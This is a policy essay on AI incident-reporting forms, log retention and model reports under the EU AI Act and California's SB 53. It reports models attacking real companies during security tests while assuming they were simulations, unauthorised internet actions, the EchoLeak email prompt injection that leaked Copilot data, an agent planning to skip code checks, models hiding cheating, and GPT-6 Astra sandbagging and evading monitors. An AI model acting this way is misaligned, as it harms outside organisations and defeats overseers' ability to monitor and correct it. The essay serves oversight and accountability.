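This view is based partly on restarting the models at points within the recorded runs and changing the evidence available to them. The three incidents studied in depth differed a good deal.

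| Model | What it did in the incident | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped | In most re-runs it carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |

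These differences affect which remedy would work. The test instructions never stated which systems were off limits. A sentence listing them might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, but would probably have done less to stop Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic may not have had to file any of the three forms. The high-risk form covers other kinds of systems, and when nobody is injured or killed, SB 53 applies only if a catastrophic risk causes harm or a model deceives its developer. MLex (2026) reported uncertainty over whether the AI Act's exemption for pre-release testing covers a model that escapes its test environment. The case still shows what evidence each form would have preserved.

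| Fact | EU high-risk form | EU general-purpose template | SB 53's four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet | If the company mentions it | Yes, in the chain of events | If the company mentions it |
| Which models were involved | Yes, but with boxes for only one system | Yes | Not required |
| The instructions said there was no internet | If the company mentions it | Yes, in the root-cause analysis | If the company mentions it |
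| Outside organisations suffered the harm | If the company mentions it, since the count covers users | Yes | If the company mentions it |
| The company later changed its view of the cause | Yes, in a follow-up or final report | Yes, in an update or the final report | Only if it chooses to amend its report |

Only the general-purpose template would reliably separate a model failure from a set-up error, and probably not in the first report. Anthropic needed weeks of further work to revise its view, while the template allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In a first report, Anthropic would most likely have blamed the misconfiguration. If it had grouped the incidents because they shared that misconfiguration, the differences between the models might also have been left out.

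The misconfiguration was one cause. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but it also believes a model should behave well when other protections fail. If the form has a single box for "likely cause", a company can truthfully enter the misconfiguration and leave out the model's behaviour.

A second incident with the same model shows why that omission would be serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Repairing the faulty test environment from the first incident would therefore not prevent another incident like the British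 one. An official who had only the word "misconfiguration" from the first report would have no reason to connect the two incidents.

The EU's AI Office has since sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The template's nine items partly cover the last of these, through the provider's response. None directly requires a count of similar incidents or a list of affected countries, but both would be easy to add as coded fields. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according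 to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### What companies leave blank

AI companies have filed few reports on the new forms, but US medical-device makers have used a similar form for decades. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports filed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2010 and 2023 about devices that use AI. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained "No information".

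| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts of blanks and "No information" entries for that field add up to 65%. These questions are simple, and the answers matter more for AI than for most devices because an AI system can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

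Making a field compulsory won't always fill it, because the company may be unable to get the information. In one report, the maker of a blood-glucose meter said the user had refused to help troubleshoot. In another, the company had tried several times to reach the user without a reply. The location, however, is missing for nine in ten medical devices of all kinds, so the problem there probably lies with the form or the way people collect the data. A regulator that finds a field empty that often should fix or remove it.

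The reports were also concentrated in a few products. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of them, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table suggests a lower figure for AI devices, since the four most common device types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Two types account for 63%, and most of those reports concern a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter. These counts don't show that either product is unusually dangerous, because both may have more users or manufacturers that report more carefully, and nobody can tell without data on how much each product is used. But anyone who used these reports to look for general trends in AI devices would mostly be studying two products.

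Some of the coded entries contradicted the narratives. The form has three event types (malfunction, injury and death), and two reports carried the code for death. According to the narratives, one of those deaths was unrelated to the glucose meter, and nothing indicated that the meter had played a part in the other. An analyst who counted only the codes would find two deaths and not see that neither was clearly caused by the meter. A form could prevent this error by recording separately what harm occurred and whether the system contributed to it.

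Companies classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, a category that suits broken hardware better than AI. A skin-cancer detector developed mainly on images of pale skin, for example, might miss tumours in patients with darker skin even though the software is working exactly as it did in the factory. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's usual categories don't describe such failures well. They also found it hard to tell from the reports on the microbe-identifying machine whether the AI device was responsible for an event.

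Researchers have trouble even finding the reports that involve AI. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) searched device databases in the EU, Australia and the United States for problems with AI products. The standard naming systems for medical devices had no codes for AI, so the team screened reports by hand. They also tried automated text analysis, but it was not accurate enough. One coded field, "Does this product use AI?", would have saved much of this work. The regulator would need to define AI, because Ong and colleagues warn that manufacturers may call their products AI for marketing reasons.

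### Two broader proposals

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria and is meant as a benchmark across countries and industries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific categories such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance on the system. Further questions separate failures in the data, the model and the wider system. The framework also covers how independently the system was acting, whether several systems interacted, and which groups suffered harm, including people who never used the product.

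The European Commission says in its draft guidance that it wants to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. Its form for high-risk AI systems shares the OECD's broad categories of harm, but it has no coded field for causes and counts only users among the people affected. Adding the OECD's causal categories would bring the form closer to the framework and let officials sort reports by suspected cause.

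The OECD and CSET, the Georgetown research centre, want detailed causal categories from the start. But a company that must choose a cause early may choose the wrong one, and the wrong code can distort the statistics long after the company has changed its mind. Anthropic's July account is a good example of this problem.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that handles this better than the others. For dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage, the reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The box for what the system did has an instruction to describe observable behaviour and avoid causal explanations. Suspected causes go in a separate part, where the reporter can tick several, including data, the model, the deployment setting, user behaviour and "unknown". The receiving body gives each incident a number that links the first report to later ones.

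This template would let Anthropic tick both "model issue" and "deployment context" for its case, but wouldn't require it to. In July, the company might have ticked only "deployment context". The template also lacks known-or-estimated boxes for the causes, where they would have been most useful.

Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition, hiring and conversational AI, but nothing that clearly fits an agent that writes software or tests computer security. Such agents would end up under "other", although some of 2026's most prominent incidents involved them. An "other" category is still useful, because heavy use of it warns that the list needs new choices. The regulator should add them and keep the old ones so that past reports remain comparable.

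### Choosing the fields

A regulator could combine the best parts of these forms into a single, fairly short form. The fields below are suggestions for AI systems in general.

| Field | Type | Required from |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number and stage of report | Coded | First report |
| When the event began and when the company noticed it | Coded | First report |
| Product, underlying model, version and date of last change | Coded | First report |
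| Kind of harm, and number of users and other people affected | Coded | First report |
| Where else the same version is running | Coded | First report |
| What the system did | Narrative | First report |
| Did something go wrong around the system? | Coded | First report, "not known" allowed |
| Did the system respond properly to what it received? | Coded | First report, "not known" allowed |
| What evidence supports these two answers? | Coded | First report |
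| What caused the event, with the relevant inputs and outputs | Narrative | Final report |
| What the company changed afterwards | Narrative | Final report |

Coded fields suit the facts that officials use to sort reports, such as the date of the last model change. They can't sort reliably when some companies write "new release", others write "March build" and the rest don't mention the change.

Causes are better described in narrative than in codes, because nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might fail. Someone writing a form in 2024 is unlikely to have included "model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real". Officials can also check the codes against the narrative, as the two supposed deaths from the glucose meter show.

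The two questions about what went wrong should be separate, because the answers can combine in four ways.

| | The system responded properly | The system responded badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Something went wrong around it** | A nurse pastes in the wrong patient's notes | A misconfigured test connects a model to the internet, and the model ignores signs that its targets are real |
| **Nothing went wrong around it** | A patient's notes give no hint of heart trouble | A triage model reads only the first 200 words of a note |

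A company that blames a misconfiguration would still have to answer the second question. Both questions need a "not known" option, and the form should require evidence for each answer. The entries for Claude Mythos 5 might have changed as follows.

| Field | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Did something go wrong around the system? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system respond properly? | Probably | No |
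| Evidence | The model's written reasoning | Its reasoning, re-runs with altered evidence, and analysis of its internal activity |

An official reading the July version would see that the word "probably" was based on the model's own account. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

An explicit "not known" is also better than a blank for ordinary facts. In the FDA reports, the location of the event was blank in 369 cases and marked "No information" in the other 574. Babic and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, which is correct for statistical purposes, but they can differ for an official, because a blank may mean that nobody looked, while "not known" is a statement the official can hold the company to.

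Companies could abuse the "not known" option by choosing it for every difficult question. The regulator can limit this by accepting the answer freely in the first report and requiring an explanation in the final one. It can also compare companies. If most developers can identify the cause of nine incidents in ten and one developer identifies only three in ten, that developer either keeps poor records or isn't trying very hard.

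Staged reports let a company warn the authority before it understands the event. They work only if the later reports are compulsory, and each should list what has changed since the previous one. SB 53 makes amendments optional, so a developer could file an account like Anthropic's July one and never amend it. Staged reporting creates more paperwork for companies and more versions for officials to track, so every report needs to show its incident number and stage.

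The first report should require few fields, mainly because the company has little time. A company with two or five days should spend them stopping the harm and finding out who else is at risk, so the report should cover only what the authority needs to make its first decision. In the hospital case, that would be the model version, the date of the change and the 31 other hospitals. A long form also encourages people to guess, and they rarely correct a guess that nobody has questioned.

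The main objection to letting companies answer the harder questions later is that evidence may disappear in the meantime. That risk justifies requiring companies to preserve their logs from the first day, but not demanding a root cause within 48 hours.

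## Keeping the records behind the report

A company can report only what its records still contain when someone asks. According to act legal, the European Commission reasons in its template for general-purpose models that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten before the provider learns that anything happened. The Commission therefore considers it essential that providers record relevant information continuously, before anything goes wrong.

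In the hospital case, three organisations might hold the evidence. The hospital has the nurse's note and the ranking on her screen. The supplier has the instructions its software added to the note, and the date it changed models. If the supplier rents the language model from a developer, the developer may be the only one with the model's written reasoning. Each organisation deletes records on its own schedule, so an investigator who needs all the records must ask for them before any are deleted.

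How much evidence survives depends on how long incidents take to come to light. Suppose the delay averages 60 days and the chance that it exceeds t days is e^(−t/60). A company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have lost them by the time the incident is discovered in about 61% of cases (e^(−0.5)). If it waits 180 days, the figure falls to about 5% (e^(−3)). Real delays won't follow this curve exactly, and some are long. In August 2026, Anthropic found a security-test incident that had happened in January. If it had deleted its test records after six months, the records of that incident would already have been gone.

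### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify which records would explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment service. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation and sort the causes of failures into three groups.

- System factors are built in before the agent receives its task. They include training data, human feedback, training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to users and tools).
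- Contextual factors come from the particular task. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be broken or have too much access, or an attacker may have planted false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The label describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

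Incidents usually result from a combination of causes. For example, if a web page contains hidden instructions and the scaffolding fails to filter them, the agent may send private data to a stranger. The company could fix the filter, block the page or do both. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the causes it can help identify.

| Category | Records | Causes they help identify |
|---|---|---|
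| Activity logs | System prompt, scaffolding logs | System |
| Activity logs | User prompts, outside material the agent read | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Written reasoning, outputs, actions, time-stamps | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, copies of components | System |
| System documentation and access | Exact settings, access to the same version | All three, mainly through re-runs |
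| Tool information | Versions, permissions, stored data, state, errors | Contextual |

The incident report would contain only some of this, such as the exact version, non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component in case an investigator asked for them. It would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Investigators may need this because an agent's log can be incomplete. Screenshots of one browser session, for example, won't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier one.

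The EchoLeak flaw shows what outsiders can't learn without such records. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had let the malicious email in and the confidential data out. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures probably need different remedies, so an outsider can't judge whether Microsoft's later fix was adequate.

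### One payment, three possible causes

In another invented case, a manufacturer's AI agent pays invoices, and it sends €40,000 to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The bank statement looks the same whatever caused the payment.

| Cause | Record that settles it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hid text in the invoice that told the agent to use a new account | Everything the agent read, including text invisible to people | Filter incoming documents and warn other customers |
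| Monday's software update matched each invoice to the previous supplier's account | Change log, with the old and new code | Undo the update everywhere and check every payment since Monday |
| The company's supplier directory contained a wrong account number | The directory's contents and edit history | Correct the entry and find out who changed it |

The model's own inputs would reveal the hidden text. In the other two cases, they would show only that the surrounding software had supplied a wrong number. If the company had deleted the directory's edit history, an investigator might trace the error to the directory but still not know whether a clerk mistyped the number or a thief changed it.

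### What the law requires companies to keep

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | Six months |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years after sale |
| Information gathered about a serious incident | Providers of systemic-risk models that signed the EU Code of Practice | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
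| Descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | The same providers | 10 years after release |
| Earlier versions of model documentation | All general-purpose model providers that signed the Code's transparency chapter | 10 years after release |
| Unredacted originals of published documents | Frontier developers under California's SB 53 | Five years |

Article 19 of the AI Act sets the log rule for providers, as Baig and Kazmi explain in *Article 19*. The appliedAI Institute describes the matching rule for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The six-month minimum would have been plenty in the hospital case, but it may be too short for a hiring system that wrongly rejects older applicants, because the pattern might emerge only in annual figures. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that a hiring system's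 logs must be kept longer.

These log rules are in the postponed part of the Act, so they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The five-year rule in the EU AI Office's Code covers information that a provider gathers while tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. Ordinary logs that expired before anyone noticed a problem will still be lost. The Code also lets providers keep records of key risk decisions in different places and compile them on request. This saves work, but a decision recorded in a chat channel may be hard to find three years later.

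SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, but it sets no retention period for logs, prompts or incident evidence. A developer could file a correct incident report and let the logs expire a week later, unless another law or a court case required it to keep them.

Two technical standards are meant to give more detail on logging, but neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Once in force, the European standard should let companies that follow it presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

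The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes storage, retention, privacy and events that may signal a hazard or a major change to the system. VDE, a German engineering association, says providers are to use risk management to identify which events to log. That could leave gaps, because a supplier that didn't foresee its model cutting off long notes probably wouldn't log how much of each note the model read. But the draft does include a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

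### Identifying exactly what was running

A name like "version 4" rarely identifies an AI system well enough. Under the Code, one model can have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. An incident record with only the model's name would not have shown this change.

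Every log entry should therefore carry an identifier for the exact combination of model, system prompt, scaffolding, tools and settings. One important setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping a time-stamped history of updates, fine-tuning, safety changes, tool access and approvals.

The history needs to list each change separately. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. The company later said that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. An entry that read only "model updated" wouldn't help anyone test that explanation.

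Companies also need to keep old versions of their models in working order. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in the real incident but carried on in most re-runs. An investigator who re-ran it only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, and an investigator without the original version couldn't have re-run it.

Investigators also have to know that nobody has altered the records. The Code calls for protection of model documentation against "unintended alterations", which doesn't clearly cover deliberate ones. Sidhu and colleagues recommend monitoring logs that make any unauthorised change detectable. One common method uses a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes if anyone edits even one letter. For record rᵢ, the system computes

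hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(rᵢ)).

Each new code depends on all the earlier records, so if someone edits record 500, every code from there on stops matching. The company could recompute those codes to hide the edit, so it should send the latest code to an outsider, such as the regulator, every day. If the company needs to delete record rᵢ for privacy reasons, it can keep only H(rᵢ), and the rest of the chain can still be checked. The method can't show whether the company recorded everything.

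A complete archive would also attract thieves, because it may contain customers' secrets and examples of successful attacks. Sidhu and colleagues recommend limiting access by role and recording every access. Companies can reduce the risk further by deleting sensitive text they no longer need.

### Privacy, customers who want no logs, and cost

People tell AI systems about their health, families and legal problems, so a duty to keep every prompt would create a huge store of private information. In the EU, data-protection law can override the six-month minimum, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.19*. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information. Even without a name, a triage note may describe a patient so precisely that people who know him would recognise him.

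But much of the useful evidence isn't personal. A change-log entry reading "6 March: new model, reads first 200 words" would have explained the hospital's failure without mentioning a patient. Companies can keep such entries for years with little risk to privacy, and delete most conversations much sooner.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping the conversations themselves for a default period that companies extend when an investigation requires it. Agents that handle money, user accounts or weapons-related information could have longer periods from the start. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

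Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which the companies stored no inputs or outputs by default. A law firm may have good reasons to want such a contract. Ezell and colleagues accept that these contracts may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Those rules aren't enough for high-risk uses, since trustworthy customers have accidents too. It would be better for the customer to keep encrypted logs on its own servers and for the developer to keep the version history. Some evidence could still be lost, such as model reasoning that the developer never shows the customer.

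Screenshots cost far more to store than text. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions a day and each produces 200 kilobytes of text. Six months of logs come to about 36 terabytes, which would cost $720 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. If each session also produces 250 megabytes of screenshots, the archive grows by 45,000 terabytes and the monthly cost by $900,000. A company could reasonably keep all the text and only the screenshots taken around important actions, such as payments.

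### Preserving records once something looks wrong

Short retention periods are acceptable only if deletion stops as soon as someone suspects an incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems contains part of such a duty: until the authorities have been informed, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the guidance interprets as within 24 hours. In sectors with equivalent reporting duties, including medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so a triage supplier may have to look to medical-device law instead.

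This rule need not delay urgent repairs, because software is easy to copy. In the hospital case, the supplier should restore the old model at once. It can save the faulty model with its prompt and settings, notify the authority and make the switch on the same day.

A ban on altering the system won't stop a server from automatically deleting logs after 30 days. A fuller duty would also require the company to keep the logs from the incident and a sample of logs from other customers on the same version, and to ask its suppliers to do the same.

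A company should start preserving records on much weaker evidence than it needs to file a report, because keeping extra logs costs little and it can delete them later if the suspicion proves wrong. A company could be slow to suspect itself, so preservation shouldn't depend only on its judgement. A complaint, a monitoring alert or a manual correction could trigger it automatically. If the triage system had saved every case in which a nurse overrode its ranking, investigators looking into the heart attack would have found both near misses.

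### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Written reasoning can reveal things that actions alone don't. In one test, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Without the reasoning, the skipped checks could have looked like an oversight.

Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

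An explicit plan to break a rule is still strong evidence that an agent broke it knowingly, but the lack of one is now much weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that an agent broke a rule knowingly or by mistake, and that 1% of agents that make a mistake write something that looks like a plan to break the rule. The table compares two assumptions about how often agents that knowingly break a rule write down their plan.

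| How often they write it down | Chance it was knowing if a plan appears | Chance it was knowing if no plan appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 17% |
| 30% | 97% | 41% |

With the lower figure, finding no plan barely changes the investigator's initial 50% estimate. A company therefore shouldn't use innocent-looking reasoning as its main evidence that a model made an honest mistake. Anthropic's July account relied too heavily on such reasoning, and the company needed the saved runs and access to the models to correct it.

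Companies should still keep a model's written reasoning where it exists. They should note whether the stored text is complete or a summary, and whether training penalised the model for what it wrote, so that an investigator can judge how far to trust the text.

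## Documenting a model: the full report and the public summary

Logs show what a system did in one incident. To judge whether the developer should have released the model, an official needs to know what the developer had learned about it beforehand. The developer is meant to record this in a model report, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The public often sees only a summary of the report, and in some places the regulator does too.

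### From model cards to system cards

In the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page document explaining what the model was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, broke down error rates by age and gender.

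That format suits a model with one job. A language model has thousands of uses, and its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and filters around it. Developers therefore began publishing "system cards", which cover those parts too. Some are now very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and the company publishes separate risk reports.

A long card can still omit basic facts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists those two models' parameter counts, architectures, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

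*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably comes from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Most companies described many tests of their models, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether that law has helped.

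### What a summary leaves out

In a hypothetical case, a developer checks whether its new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The model passes four tests and fails a fifth, in which testers get usable advice by writing in a less common language. The developer adds a filter. Two of the five reviewers want to delay the release until someone has tested the filter in more languages. The other three approve it, provided the filter stays on for every customer. The public summary reads: "We assessed biological risk and found it acceptable with our safeguards."

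This sentence is true, but it omits the failed test, the disagreement and the condition. Three months later, the developer switches the filter off for a large customer because it kept blocking the customer's legitimate research. The original conclusion no longer holds, but people who have read only the summary can't tell.

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had given the alignment risk, meaning the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". A reader who had only the summary could not have noticed the error.

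On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had assessed as very low. According to the card, Opus 5 was not more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the security-test break-ins, which involved Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 in a different configuration. In its card for the later 5.1 versions, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

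The risk rating is still low, and none of this shows that Opus 5 is dangerous. But its July summary depended partly on a rating of Fable 5 that Anthropic had given before it knew about the incidents. With one extra sentence, such as "this assessment assumes that our rating of Fable 5 still stands", readers would have known to recheck the summary if that rating changed.

### The EU design: a full report for the regulator

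Under the EU AI Office's Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models give the office a full Model Report by the time they release a model. They may redact only what national security law requires. Among other things, the report contains:

- a description of the model, its versions and how it differs from the company's other models
- the system prompt and the principles the model is supposed to follow
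- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the results of the relevant tests, with their methods.

In the virus case, the AI Office would see the failed test, the filter and the condition that the filter must stay on. If the developer switched the filter off, it would have to update the report, with a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report had changed. Because switching off the filter was a deliberate change, the developer would also have to finish a new risk assessment before the unfiltered version reached the customer.

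The report might still omit the two dissenting reviewers. The Code requires a description of the decision but not of any disagreement, so "the safety committee approved the release after review" could satisfy it. A field for dissenting views and the reasons for them would fix this with little extra work.

The deadlines also leave gaps. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release. Until then, the office has only an interim version, which includes the justification and any major changes to the wider risks but not necessarily the test results. For later updates, the provider has five business days after the update is "confirmed", meaning approved by the company's own managers. Slow internal approval therefore delays the deadline, although the Code expects providers to finish updates within a reasonable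 time.

For its most capable models, a provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools and access let it do) have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, contains a looser commitment to "determine whether to update" every six months. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model's capabilities stay the same but it gains access to customers' email, the Code's exception for unchanged models would no longer apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI separately lists new uses that materially increase risk as a reason to update, so the difference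 matters mainly for changes the company considers minor.

The public is entitled to much less. Providers publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

### The California design: summaries for everyone

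The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts more weight on publication. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety framework.

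The state doesn't receive a fuller version of this report. In the virus case, California's officials would read the same sentence as everyone else.

The developer's framework also defines when a model is "substantially modified". On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The EU Code requires a provider to consider whether a product like this materially changes how people use the model or what it can do. California's test is whether the model counts as modified under the company's own definition. OpenAI published the appendix anyway, but another developer might not.

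SB 53 covers risks from internal use that the EU report can miss. An EU Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model that a company only uses internally may never have one. In California, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

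Both parts of that rule are loose. A developer that made no assessment during the period has nothing to summarise, and the law doesn't require it to report that. The schedule matters because development is fast. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. On a yearly schedule, all three releases could fall between two summaries.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law requires large developers to publish results as well as intentions, so Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* goes too far in saying that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". But the analysis is right to complain that the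 law doesn't require independent audits, and officials can't verify much from a summary.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a specific claim such as "three of 200 attempts got past the filter" is much easier to disprove than a claim that a risk was "acceptable".

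| What an official wants to check | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company accepted the risk | Detailed justification | Summary of assessments and results |
| What would overturn that conclusion | Conditions stated in advance | Not required |
| Which standing instructions the model had | System prompt | Not required |
| What changed since the last report | Changelog with reasons | New report if the model is substantially modified |
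| Whether reviewers disagreed | Only if the company mentions it | Not required |
| Risks from a model used only internally | No Model Report until the model goes on the market | Periodic summary of any assessment |

The regimes partly make up for each other's gaps. A company that operates in both places has to publish its risk summaries for California, and Europeans can read them too, but California's officials can't read the full report in Brussels.

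### Has anyone broken SB 53?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least twice. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. A framework doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can explain what it means on the day it releases a model.

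The September dispute was about missing results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its required framework under SB 53, sets out three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the three models OpenAI released from June to September assigned no tiers. They instead used the company's older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explained how its practices fit the regulations.

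In its newer framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. But SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment it makes under the framework, including the results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish the result in some form. If it didn't assess Astra for this, it would have to show that its framework allowed it to skip the assessment. Its best defence is probably that the long section on alignment in Astra's card is the required summary, since SB 53 allows the summary to be part of a larger document and prescribes no headings.

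An outsider can roughly work out the missing cyber tier, because the older framework's "Critical" level closely resembles Tier 3 in the newer one. The loss-of-control tier is harder to work out. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection in various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI considers that "reliable". California could prevent disputes over missing results by requiring a table with one row for each risk category in a developer's framework, giving either the result or the reason for leaving it out.

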